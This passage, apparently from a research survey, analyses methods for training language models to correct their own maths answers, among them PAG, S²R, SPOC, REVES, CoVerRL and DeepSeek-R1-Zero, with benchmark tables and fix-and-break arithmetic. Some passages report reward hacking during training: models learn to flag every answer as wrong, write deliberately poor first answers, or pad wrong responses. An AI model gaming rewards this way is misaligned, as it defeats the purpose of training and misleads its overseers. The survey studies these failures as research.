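Adding random pairs raised the score by 1.2 points, and choosing them by the rules added another 3.1. Ding and colleagues credit the 3.1 points to the additional examples of correction. But the rules also balance right and wrong final answers, which can improve reinforcement learning even without correction. A run with balanced sets but no preference for corrections would separate the two effects.

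### How much of the gain comes from correction

Octopus scored 9.5 points above the untrained model, but GSPO on single answers gained 8.5 points without training correction. The difference of about one point includes the effect of everything else that distinguishes Octopus, such as its initial fine-tuning on the larger model's solutions. That fine-tuning alone added only 1.2 points, but it may have helped more by giving reinforcement learning a better starting point, which the baselines lacked. Benchmark scores for GSPO started from the same fine-tuned model would show how much of the difference remains without this advantage.

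Ding and colleagues plot higher accuracy on MMStar after the marker than before it. Accuracy also kept rising when they added more markers, even though the model had trained on only one revision. This is encouraging, but they don't report how many wrong answers the trained model corrected or how many correct answers it made wrong, so we can't tell from the plots whether it became better at finding errors or merely more accurate when solving a problem again.

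The first answer may also be a weak baseline. On MathVista, Octopus used an average of 1,063 tokens for both answers together, about as many as GSPO used for one (1,041). Octopus's first answers are therefore probably much shorter than GSPO's, and some of the improvement after the marker may only recover accuracy the model would have had if it had reasoned longer the first time. Comparing final scores avoids this problem. With nearly equal numbers of tokens, Octopus scored 82.1 and GSPO 81.0, a difference of 11 questions in 1,000.

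## Checking before revising: PAG, S²R and their successors

SCoRe and Octopus always produce a second answer, even when the model has no reason to doubt its first. In other methods, the model first judges its answer and revises it only if it finds the answer wrong. This protects correct answers from careless revision, but it doesn't help if the model approves every answer.

### The arithmetic of selective revision

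Let p again be first-attempt accuracy. The hit rate h is the share of wrong answers that the model judges wrong, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of right answers that it judges wrong. Let s be the chance that revising a flagged wrong answer makes it right, and d the chance that revising a flagged right answer makes it wrong. A wrong answer becomes right only if the model flags it and the revision succeeds, so the fix rate c is hs. The break rate b is fd, and

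net gain = (1 − p)hs − pfd.

A model that always revises has h = f = 1. Checking first reduces both fixes and breaks, so it helps if it removes enough breaks to make up for the fixes it loses. The model gains overall when

h/f > (p/(1 − p)) · (d/s).

After training with PAG (Policy as Generative Verifier), the method of Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 62.2% of the MATH500 problems correctly on its first attempt. It classified 65.8% of its wrong answers and 8.8% of its right answers as wrong. At these rates, it would revise 249 of its 378 wrong answers and 55 of its 622 right ones in every 1,000 problems.

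Final accuracy was 65.2%, so the model fixed 30 more answers than it broke. Jiang and colleagues don't report the two counts separately. If the model broke none of the 55 right answers, it fixed 30 of the 249 wrong ones, or 12%. If it broke all 55, it fixed 85, or 34%. In either case, it failed to fix most of the errors it found.

Here h/f is about 7.5 and p/(1 − p) is 1.6, so the model gains as long as d is less than about 4.5 times s. If p were 95% and h/f stayed the same, the model would gain only if s were more than 2.5 times d.

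### How PAG rewards answers and verdicts

In PAG, the same model writes the answers and judges them. After the first attempt, the model is prompted to check the solution step by step, explain any mistake, and end by stating whether the answer is correct or wrong. It writes a second attempt only if the verdict is "wrong". Most experiments allow two attempts with one check between them.

During training, each answer earns the usual reward of 1 or 0, and a verdict earns 1 if it agrees with the answer key and 0 if not. The second attempt also receives SCoRe's progress bonus, with α = 1. Training uses PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and starts from an instruction-tuned model, without correction examples or a separate first stage.

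Jiang and colleagues pass no credit between turns, so a verdict gains nothing from the answer that follows it. When they removed this restriction, the model learned to call every answer wrong. The rewards explain why. Suppose the model believes its answer is right with probability q. Leaving out the progress bonus, the verdict "correct" earns q on average and ends the response. The verdict "wrong" leads to a second attempt, and together they earn

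(1 − q)(1 + s) + q(1 − d).

If the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one when it revises, d is zero and saying "wrong" earns at least as much as saying "correct" at every value of q. When the model calls a right answer wrong, it loses the reward for the verdict but makes up for this by repeating the answer. With s = 23% and d = 28%, the model would still do better to say "wrong" unless it was at least 82% sure of its answer.

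Two other experiments show how the remaining rewards depend on each other. In the first, only the last output earned a reward, whether it was an answer or a verdict. With at most two attempts, this reward equals the correctness of the final answer, because the verdict "correct" ends the response and earns 1 only if the first answer was right. The model learned to call every answer correct, which kept its first answer without copying it.

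In the second experiment, the first answer earned no reward of its own but shared in the reward for the verdict. The model learned to write arbitrary first answers, which are easy to judge wrong, and then to solve the problem on its second attempt. This is the same kind of failure as the deliberate errors in Octopus, except that here the model gains reward by making the verdict easy.

PAG also normalises advantages separately for answers and verdicts. Usually they are normalised together over the whole batch, so the spread of rewards for one affects the size of updates for the other. The evidence for this change is weak. Final accuracy on MATH500 was 64.7% with neither separate normalisation nor the progress bonus, 64.7% with separate normalisation alone, 64.4% with the bonus alone, and 65.2% with both. The highest and lowest scores differ by only four problems out of 500, and Jiang and colleagues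 report no repeated training runs.

### What PAG gains

The table shows accuracy on MATH500, averaged over 32 responses per problem. Methods other than PAG revise every answer.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, first | Final | Net gain | Llama3-8B, first | Final | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 52.4% | −0.8 | 28.7% | 26.6% | −2.1 |
| Single attempts | 61.6% | 62.4% | +0.8 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 0 |
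| Two attempts | 62.1% | 64.0% | +1.9 | 33.3% | 35.4% | +2.1 |
| SCoRe, reimplemented | 61.9% | 63.9% | +2.0 | 32.0% | 35.2% | +3.2 |
| PAG | 62.2% | 65.2% | +3.0 | 35.1% | 36.7% | +1.6 |

PAG has the best final accuracy on both models. On Qwen, its first attempts are about as good as those of the other methods that train two attempts, but its revisions add more. On Llama, it has the smallest net gain from revision of the three, and its lead comes from better first attempts.

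PAG can use three outputs per problem, counting the check, so Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen to make three attempts without checking. That model reached 64.5%, which narrows PAG's lead from 1.2 points to 0.7. PAG probably uses less compute than three attempts, since at the measured rates it revises only about 30% of its answers.

In the selective-revision ablation, the model wrote a verdict on each answer but made a second attempt whatever the verdict was. The share of answers it changed fell quickly, as in plain two-attempt training. Writing a verdict therefore isn't enough to stop the model from copying its first answer, and the verdict also has to control whether the model revises.

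Jiang and colleagues report that PAG raised the accuracy of Qwen's verdicts from 30.3% to 81.7%, but much of the gain probably comes from learning the required format. Before training, many of the model's checks probably lacked the required closing sentence, since it called 52.9% of its right answers correct and only 4.4% of its wrong answers wrong. If every check had ended in a clear verdict, the model would have rejected right answers ten times as often as wrong ones, which is unlikely. The reimplemented SCoRe model scored 8.2%, presumably because many of its checks also lacked the closing sentence, so that score is weak evidence about whether SCoRe training harms error detection.

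A better baseline is a judge that approves every answer, which would be right on 62.2% of the trained model's answers. PAG's accuracy of 81.7% is well above that. The model can also choose among several independent answers by picking the one for which it gives the verdict "correct" the highest probability. This method beat majority voting by about one point on MATH500.

PAG also compares well with extra sampling. Jiang and colleagues either sampled K solutions and applied one round of self-correction, or sampled 2K solutions independently, and took a majority vote in both cases. Self-correction at K = 8 beat independent sampling at K = 32. The tokens spent on checking probably don't explain an advantage this large.

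### What the comparison with SCoRe can show

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reimplemented SCoRe reached a final accuracy of 63.9%, against 64.0% for plain two-attempt training, even though the SCoRe model changed its answers more often. The extra changes must have replaced wrong answers with other wrong answers, or corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. So keeping a model from copying its first answer is not enough to make it correct more errors.

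The result is weaker evidence about SCoRe itself, because Google DeepMind hasn't released SCoRe's code and Jiang and colleagues wrote their own version. They used PPO instead of the original's REINFORCE and a bonus weight of 1 instead of 10, though they report that weights of 5 and 10 worked no better.

A more important difference may be the KL penalty. SCoRe's first stage uses a strong one to hold the first attempt in place, but Jiang and colleagues state that they applied no KL regularisation and list its coefficient as zero. They describe the original constraint but don't say whether or how they reproduced it. Without that constraint, Stage I would be ordinary training on the second attempt's reward, and a result close to plain two-attempt training would be unsurprising. Including the penalty might have caused other problems, since Cho and colleagues found that it made Stage I break down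 on a Qwen model of the same size.

Qwen also had less to gain, since before training it lost only 0.8 points by revising, against Gemini's 11.2.

On the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SCoRe did slightly better than plain two-attempt training. Its average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.8% to 37.4% between attempts, compared with 35.8% to 36.9% for plain training and 36.3% to 38.3% for PAG. SCoRe had the largest gain, but PAG had the best final average. On one of the four benchmarks, Minerva Math, SCoRe had the highest final accuracy, at 37.7% to PAG's 37.2%. These experiments suggest that two-stage training brings little benefit on small models, but they don't show that the original results on Gemini were wrong.

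Jiang and colleagues also support their claim that PAG prevents collapse with the answer-change ratio, the share of responses in which the second answer differs from the first. The ratio is clear for plain training and SCoRe, which always produce two answers. PAG sometimes produces only one, so its ratio depends on how Jiang and colleagues count those problems, which they don't state.

The choice of which problems to count could reverse the comparison. By the rates above, PAG revises about 30% of its answers. If it changed half of those, the ratio would be 50% among revised problems but 15% among all problems. The ratio among revised problems would be high partly because the model has just judged those answers wrong. To compare PAG with the other methods, the ratio should cover all problems and count an unrevised answer as unchanged.

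### Learning to check from examples

PAG relies on reinforcement learning to teach the model to judge its answers. Other methods first fine-tune the model on examples of checking answers. These include *ReVISE* (2025), which trains a model to verify and refine its answers, and the self-rewarding correction of Xiong and colleagues.

*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a model on trial-and-error traces. Each trace alternates solutions with checks. It contains up to four solutions, and only the last is correct. The failed solutions come from the model being trained, and problems that are harder for it get longer traces. The training loss covers only the checks and the final solution, so the model doesn't learn to write the failed solutions.

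S²R compares two kinds of check. A problem-solving check solves the problem again and compares the answers, while a confirmative check tests the given answer without re-solving the problem. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the confirmative check had a higher hit rate than the problem-solving check (68.0% versus 56.7%) but also a higher false-alarm rate (17.2% versus 8.8%).

Ma and colleagues chose confirmative checks because these gave verdicts less biased towards approval. However, by the formula above, if s and d are equal, confirmative checks give a larger net gain only when first-attempt accuracy is below about 57%. At 80% accuracy, they do so only if revisions fix flagged errors at a rate at least about three times that at which they break right answers.

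After fine-tuning, Ma and colleagues tried two forms of reinforcement learning. The outcome-level form gives the whole response +1 if the last solution is right and −1 if it isn't. The step-level form gives each solution +1 or −1 for its correctness, and each verdict +1 or −1 for its accuracy. It compares each step only with steps that follow the same sequence of earlier rewards. For example, it compares a second solution after a detected error with other solutions in that position, where success is rarer than on a first attempt.

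The table shows accuracy on MATH500. The long-reasoning control is a model fine-tuned on the same number of examples from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model.

| Model | Fine-tuning examples | Untrained | Long-reasoning control | S²R fine-tuning | Then step-level RL | Then outcome-level RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3,111 | 51.0% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 83.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 4,366 | 51.2% | 60.4% | 61.2% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
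| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,614 | 48.0% | 51.4% | 49.6% | 53.6% | 55.0% |

Accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 81.6%, but the control, which used no special traces, came within seven problems in 500 of that result. On Llama, the control did better. Most of the rise on Qwen2.5-Math-7B therefore probably comes from teaching a base model to write out full solutions. Reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems per model added at most another 2.8 points, but the control was not trained this way, so it's unclear how much the checks contributed.

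More direct evidence is that, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both forms of reinforcement learning raised the rate of fixes and lowered the rate of breaks. Outcome-level training didn't collapse, even though a similar reward led PAG's model to approve every answer. One likely reason is that S²R starts from a model that can already check its work, and a KL penalty keeps the trained model close to it.

SPOC (spontaneous self-correction) also puts answers and checks in a single response, with no new prompt between them. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built SPOC's examples by sampling several solutions per problem from the model itself. They then showed the model a correct solution next to the one it had to check and asked for a short explanation of any error and a yes-or-no verdict. Each example contains either a wrong solution, its check and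 a correct solution, or just a correct solution and its check. Giving the two kinds about equal weight improved the verdicts and made the later reinforcement learning more stable.

Reinforcement learning ran for 256 steps with a batch size of 2,048, using problems from NuminaMath, a large mathematics dataset. It rewarded each solution and each verdict separately. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way scored 61.0% on MATH500, compared with 59.8% and 58.4% under two schemes that didn't reward verdicts for accuracy.

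| Model, MATH500 | Untrained | Trained on single answers | SPOC, first solution | SPOC, second solution | Fixes | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.2% | 55.2% | 59.0% | 61.0% | 18 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 65.8% | 74.2% | 77.0% | 77.4% | 5 | 3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 75.6% | 76.6% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 1 | 1 |

Most of SPOC's improvement is in the first solution. Revision accounts for only 0.4 of the 11.6 points that Llama-3.1-70B gained. The model's verdicts on its own answers were 80.0% accurate, but approving every answer would have been 77.0% accurate, and the model flagged only 15 of its 115 wrong answers.

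Still, learning to check may improve first attempts. SPOC's first solutions beat those of the model trained on single answers in all three cases. Jiang and colleagues found that training Qwen only to judge solutions raised the accuracy of its first attempts. If this holds up, learning to check has a benefit that net gain doesn't measure.

The smaller Llama model flagged 135 of its 205 wrong answers and 29 of its 295 right ones, rates very close to PAG's. Zhao and colleagues report revisions of only 79 of those wrong answers and don't explain what happened to the other 56. The model fixed 23% of the 79 but broke 28% of the 29 right answers it revised, so its accuracy rose only because the check flagged more wrong answers than right ones.

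SPOC shows no clear benefit for a model that already reasons at length. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 88.9% without SPOC in its own chat format, and 87.2% with SPOC's strongest training algorithm. Its lower score of 62.6% before SPOC training was measured in an unsuitable chat format.

Jiang and colleagues quote a rise in accuracy from 25.0% to 29.4% for Xiong and colleagues' self-rewarding correction on Llama3-8B. Its net gain of 4.4 points is larger than PAG's 1.6, but its final accuracy is 7.3 points lower. Zhao and colleagues quote 27.9% for a fine-tuned version and 33.9% when a gold-standard reward model assists it, which suggests that poor verdicts lower the fine-tuned version's accuracy by about six points.

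### Training for longer chains of revisions

When a model revises several times, rewarding the whole sequence for its last answer gives earlier wrong answers the same credit as a final right one. *REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by turning each step into a separate exercise.

Their method first has the current model revise its answer repeatedly until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. It keeps only the sequences in which a wrong first answer is eventually corrected. From each answer in these sequences, it builds one prompt for revising the answer and another for judging it. The model then trains on these prompts and the original problems with ordinary single-answer reinforcement learning. The method generates new prompts every epoch to limit distribution shift, and generating them only once worked much worse in the ablation.

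The reasoning is that the chance of success within K attempts is a sum over attempts. Each term is the chance of reaching that attempt without having succeeded, multiplied by the chance of then succeeding. Raising the chance of recovery from any wrong answer the model actually reaches therefore raises the total, as long as the chance of reaching that wrong answer stays the same.

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with up to four attempts. In the first test, attempts ended as soon as an answer matched the answer key. In the second, REVES and the single-answer model stopped according to their own confidence, measured from the token probabilities near the end of each answer, while PAG used its own stopping procedure. Only the second test measures intrinsic self-correction, because the first relies on the answer key.

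| Training | MATH500, first | With key | Without key | AIME 2025, first | With key | Without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 76.1% | 79.4% | 78.6% | 10.4% | 13.4% | 12.5% |
| PAG | 76.1% | 80.8% | 77.2% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| REVES | 76.8% | 85.6% | 76.2% | 9.3% | 22.3% | 15.1% |

REVES corrected 38% of its initial errors on MATH500 with the key, while the model trained on single answers corrected 14%. Without the key, REVES lost its gain from revising and scored slightly below its first attempt. On AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems, it kept almost half of the gain without the key.

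This may be because, under the formula for net gain, poor decisions about when to stop do more harm on MATH500, where more than three quarters of the first answers are right, than on AIME, where more than 90% are wrong. The training may add to this problem, because the feedback in its mathematics revision prompts is always that the previous response is incorrect.

Success with the key also doesn't prove that the model has learned to repair errors. Liu and colleagues unintentionally illustrate this in a proof that compares two models. One always gives the same answer out of N possibilities, and the other guesses at random each time. Both are right with probability 1/N on the first attempt, but with K attempts and a key, the guesser succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^K. Training that only made REVES's retries more varied would also raise its score with the key.

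### Training without an answer key

All these methods need an answer key during training. Where none exists, a model can sample many answers and treat the most common one as correct, an approach called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can reinforce mistakes that the samples share.

Suppose all ten samples for a problem are wrong and four of them agree. Those four wrongly earn a reward, but the other six correctly earn none, so 60% of the rewards are right even though the chosen answer is wrong. Training makes agreement more common. Once nine samples give the same wrong answer, only 10% of the rewards are right, and the model produces few other answers that could help it recover. When Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%.

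Their method, CoVerRL, adds a check in which the model judges several of the solutions that reached the majority answer. The problem stays in training only if more than half of the verdicts are "correct". To train the model as a judge, CoVerRL labels the majority answer correct and the least common answer incorrect. When a verdict is "incorrect", the model also writes revised solutions, which earn a reward if they match the majority answer. Reward accuracy stayed above 90% throughout training.

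On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B trained with CoVerRL scored 76.8% on the first attempt and 79.6% after revision, while the TTRL model went from 73.8% to 74.2%. The other two models gained 2.9 and 3.4 points from revising, about as much as PAG's Qwen model gained when trained with an answer key. This is impressive given that CoVerRL also uses majority votes to train the verdicts.

But the judge learns from the same votes it is supposed to correct. If most samples share a mistaken answer, that answer is labelled correct. The answers labelled incorrect are the rarest ones, so the judge may learn to reject unusual answers more than to find errors in popular ones.

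The results on harder problems suggest that shared mistakes still pass the model's check. On AIME 2024, Pan and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts were 58.8% accurate, while its first attempts were right 14.6% of the time. Rejecting every answer would have been 85.4% accurate. The model must have failed to reject at least 31% of its wrong answers, even if it also rejected all its right ones.

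## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reflection under a reward for the final answer alone

The methods so far all ask the model for a second answer, a check or both. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had begun to reconsider its work without being asked. Its training rewarded only a correct final answer in the required format. OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that its o1 model had learned to recognise and correct its mistakes through reinforcement learning, but it published few details of the training. DeepSeek described its method and released the model.

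### What DeepSeek did and reported

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. This approach is now known as zero-RL. The prompt asked for a reasoning process followed by an answer, each between its own pair of tags. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and GRPO compared them with one another.

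The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. Neither part depended on whether the model revised its work. For reasoning tasks, Guo and colleagues used only verifiable rewards, because a policy can score well on a learned reward model without solving the problem.

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. According to the revised version of the paper, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 responses reached 86.7%. Responses also grew steadily longer. Guo and colleagues counted uses of ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

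These counts are hard to interpret. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the limit on response length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The spikes in "wait" came at about the same time, so they may partly result from the new limit. Longer responses also contain more of most words. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's responses to MATH problems were about eight times as long as the base model's. If the five- to sevenfold rise is in words per response, reflective words may not have become a larger share of the text.

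The paper's best-known evidence is a transcript from partway through training. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets a fourth-degree equation. After some steps that the paper omits, the model writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and starts squaring again.

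The printed excerpt stops before the model reaches an answer. The correct answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The fourth-degree equation was right the first time, and the restart repeats the same steps, so the excerpt shows the model starting over but not finding or repairing an error.

### How a reward for the answer can reinforce retrying

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If responses that contain a retry are right more often than the others in their group, the tokens that begin the retry become more likely, even though there is no reward for retrying itself.

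Suppose 4 of 16 responses to a problem include a retry, and 2 of those 4 are right. Of the other 12, 3 are right. The mean reward is 5/16, or 0.31, and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each right response has an advantage of +1.48 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.67.

| Responses | Number | Right | Sum of advantages | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a retry | 4 | 2 | +1.62 | +0.40 |
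| Without a retry | 12 | 3 | −1.62 | −0.13 |

On average, each update makes the model slightly more likely to retry, and this continues as long as retrying increases the expected reward.

The comparison with the group average is only a rough guide, because a model may retry mainly when its current answer is probably wrong. Suppose that after a doubtful answer, stopping succeeds 5% of the time and retrying succeeds 20% of the time, while the group's average is 50%. Responses with a retry then do worse than the group, but stopping would do worse still. Since a baseline doesn't change the average update, training still shifts probability toward the choice that succeeds more often from the same point in the text, which here is retrying.

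That difference is the net gain from earlier, (1 − p)c − pb, where p is now the accuracy of the answers the model might reconsider. A final-answer reward encourages retrying when the net gain is positive and discourages it when the net gain is negative. The negative case is probably part of why plain two-attempt training ended in copying.

Revising can more easily produce a net gain on hard problems, because fewer first answers are correct and at risk of being broken. The untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 11.2 points on MATH by revising. It would have gained about 3.5 points if it had fixed and broken answers at the same rates but started from R1-Zero's starting accuracy on AIME, 15.6%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since errors on harder problems are harder to fix. R1-Zero could also revise selectively, as PAG does.

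This mechanism can strengthen retrying only if retrying already appears in the samples, which is the same limit that led Octopus to construct its corrections. The reward also does little to remove useless reflection. If a "wait" makes no difference to the answer, it is reinforced in right responses and discouraged in wrong ones, and these effects cancel on average. Only the small KL penalty then affects how often it appears, so it can persist.

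### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V3-Base reflected before DeepSeek trained it into R1-Zero. They gave it 500 MATH problems with DeepSeek's prompt and found a fair number of reflective responses. In one, the model starts counting the entries in the first rows of Pascal's triangle, writes "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and gives a correct general formula. Nearly all the other base models they tested also reflected.

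The study counted reflection only when both a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini detected it, to reduce false positives. The keywords excluded "wait" because it often appeared without any reconsideration. However, a problem counted as showing reflection if any of its eight responses did, which can make a rare behaviour look common. If 2% of responses contained reflection, about 15% of problems would count as showing it.

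R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so training amplified the behaviour. The base model already reflected sometimes, although the phrase "aha moment" suggests that reflection first appeared during training. Text in the pretraining data is one likely source of the behaviour.

Liu and colleagues also examined whether R1-Zero's responses were more accurate when they contained reflection. They took the problems for which at least one of eight responses contained reflection, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without it. On nearly half of these problems, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

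This is weaker evidence against reflection than it first appears. R1-Zero gets 95.9% of MATH500 right, so on many problems responses with and without reflection may both have been almost always correct, leaving little room for a difference. If the model tends to reflect when its reasoning is going badly, the reflective responses also start at a disadvantage. A fair test would stop the model at the same point in its reasoning and compare letting it continue with making it answer immediately. Liu and colleagues note that reflection might have helped during training by widening the range of solutions the model tried.

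### Why longer responses are weak evidence

Researchers often took R1-Zero's growing responses as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues showed that GRPO itself can lengthen responses. In its original form, GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in it. A token in response i then carries the weight

Aᵢ / |oᵢ|,

where Aᵢ is the response's advantage and |oᵢ| its length. In a wrong response the advantage is negative, so a greater length dilutes the penalty on each token. In a right response, a greater length dilutes the credit. Training therefore favours short right answers and long wrong ones.

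The effect can increase reflection directly. Suppose the model reaches a wrong answer after 500 tokens, with the advantages from the example above. If it stops, the token that ends the response gets a weight of −0.67/500. If it writes "wait" and continues to another wrong answer at 5,000 tokens, "wait" gets −0.67/5,000. Both responses fail, but the update discourages stopping ten times as strongly as it discourages "wait". The model can therefore learn to keep writing after a wrong answer without learning to correct it.

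Liu and colleagues removed the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to problems the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. They call the result Dr. GRPO. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary GRPO kept lengthening responses after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong responses than ordinary GRPO and had similar accuracy. Responses still grew along with the reward early in training under Dr. GRPO, so the bias explains only part of the growth.

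It's unclear how much of this applies to R1-Zero. The formula in Guo and colleagues' paper doesn't divide by response length, but their code might. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided by length, even though PPO's formula doesn't.

The lengths that Liu and colleagues report give another clue. They measured the average number of characters per response on the 500 MATH problems.

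| Responses | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Wrong and right responses grew by almost the same factor, whereas a strong length bias should have lengthened the wrong ones more. R1-Zero's remaining errors were also probably on harder problems, where responses tend to be longer. The figures leave out responses that hit the length limit, which could hide some very long failures. Still, they suggest that the bias was not the main reason R1-Zero's responses grew. Perhaps they grew because longer reasoning helped, whether or not the extra text was reflection.

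### What changed in other base models

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that zero-RL can change how a model reasons. They trained ten base models with GRPO on about 8,000 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only right answers. They then had GPT-4o judge whether responses contained behaviours including verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working) and enumeration (trying cases one by one). They used this method instead of counting words, which they found to be only weakly related to reflection.

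The table shows six of the models. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks, while the judgments cover responses to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

| Base model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% | 49.6% | Verification and backtracking rose from near 0% to about 50% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% | 29.2% | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
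| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3% | 55.2% | Frequent from the start, with little change |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9% | 61.9% | Frequent from the start, with little change |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3% | 18.6% | Rare throughout |

The clearest case is Mistral-Small-24B, which almost never checked its work before training but did so in about half of its responses afterwards, even though the reward did not require checking. In one published example, the trained model substitutes its first solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails, tries another possibility and reaches the right answer.

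Training also did more than help the model choose better among answers the base model would have produced anyway. After training, Mistral-Small-24B solved more problems in one attempt than the base model solved in eight. With 128 attempts per problem, the trained model still led by about 13 points.

But models also improved without reflecting more. Mistral-7B-v0.1 gained 13.3 points while verification and backtracking stayed rare. Its responses also grew longer, but Zeng and colleagues found that much of the extra text was incoherent and mixed several languages. Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, which isn't in the table, gained 22.3 points, slightly more than Mistral-Small-24B, though its responses didn't get notably longer. So neither higher accuracy nor greater response length shows that a model has learned to reflect. The behaviours GPT-4o identified are better evidence, but it recorded only whether a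 check occurred, not whether the check changed the answer.

### How starting behaviour affects what training can bring out

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does, models that rarely backtrack should gain less from it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 is one way to reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4.

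The base models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B are similar in size and started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen had verified and backtracked much more often than Llama. Even Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked, so model size doesn't fully explain the difference.

Llama and Qwen can differ in many ways, so Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's behaviour directly. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used backtracking, either alone or with other strategies. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. When they instead fine-tuned it on examples with no reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as the real solutions, it reached only 30% to 35% accuracy, so more tokens alone didn't help.

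Fine-tuning on solutions with wrong final answers worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones, as long as the wrong solutions showed the same behaviours. This fits the account of retrying above, in which the examples only have to make the model try again often enough for the reward to reinforce successful attempts. They don't have to teach it to solve the problem. When the examples mixed all the strategies, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but reduced setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

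The experiment can't show that backtracking is essential, since every set of examples with real reasoning included it. Countdown also suits backtracking unusually well, because a player can check any candidate with simple arithmetic, and trying combinations one after another is a natural way to play. The same examples might help less in tasks where errors are harder to recognise.

Word counts can also mislead in the other direction. At first, Qwen wrote out its checks, for instance that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Late in training, it tried one combination after another until one worked, without commenting on the failures. A count of reflective words would have fallen even though the search continued.

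A study of models working in Korean supports the view that a model's starting ability matters. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models that corrected errors fairly well in English but poorly in Korean. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, corrected 67.8% of a set of wrong student solutions in English and 34.7% in Korean.

They trained three models with GRPO, rewarding right answers and correct format. For each benchmark, they chose 100 problems that the model had originally got wrong. They gave the trained model its own wrong solutions and measured how often it found and fixed the mistakes. In a second experiment, they first fine-tuned about 100 neurons that were especially important for processing Korean. The examples were corrections that began in English, continued in a mixture of English and Korean, and ended in Korean.

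| Model and Korean benchmark | Errors corrected after reinforcement learning alone | Errors corrected when fine-tuning came first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 4% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 29% | 68% |

Reinforcement learning alone led to little self-correction in Korean, even in models that could correct errors in English. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model needs to reason well in a language before reinforcement learning can help it correct itself in that language. But the fine-tuning examples were corrections, so the improvement may come from practice at correcting errors as much as from better reasoning in Korean. Fine-tuning on Korean solutions that contain no corrections would help separate the two effects.

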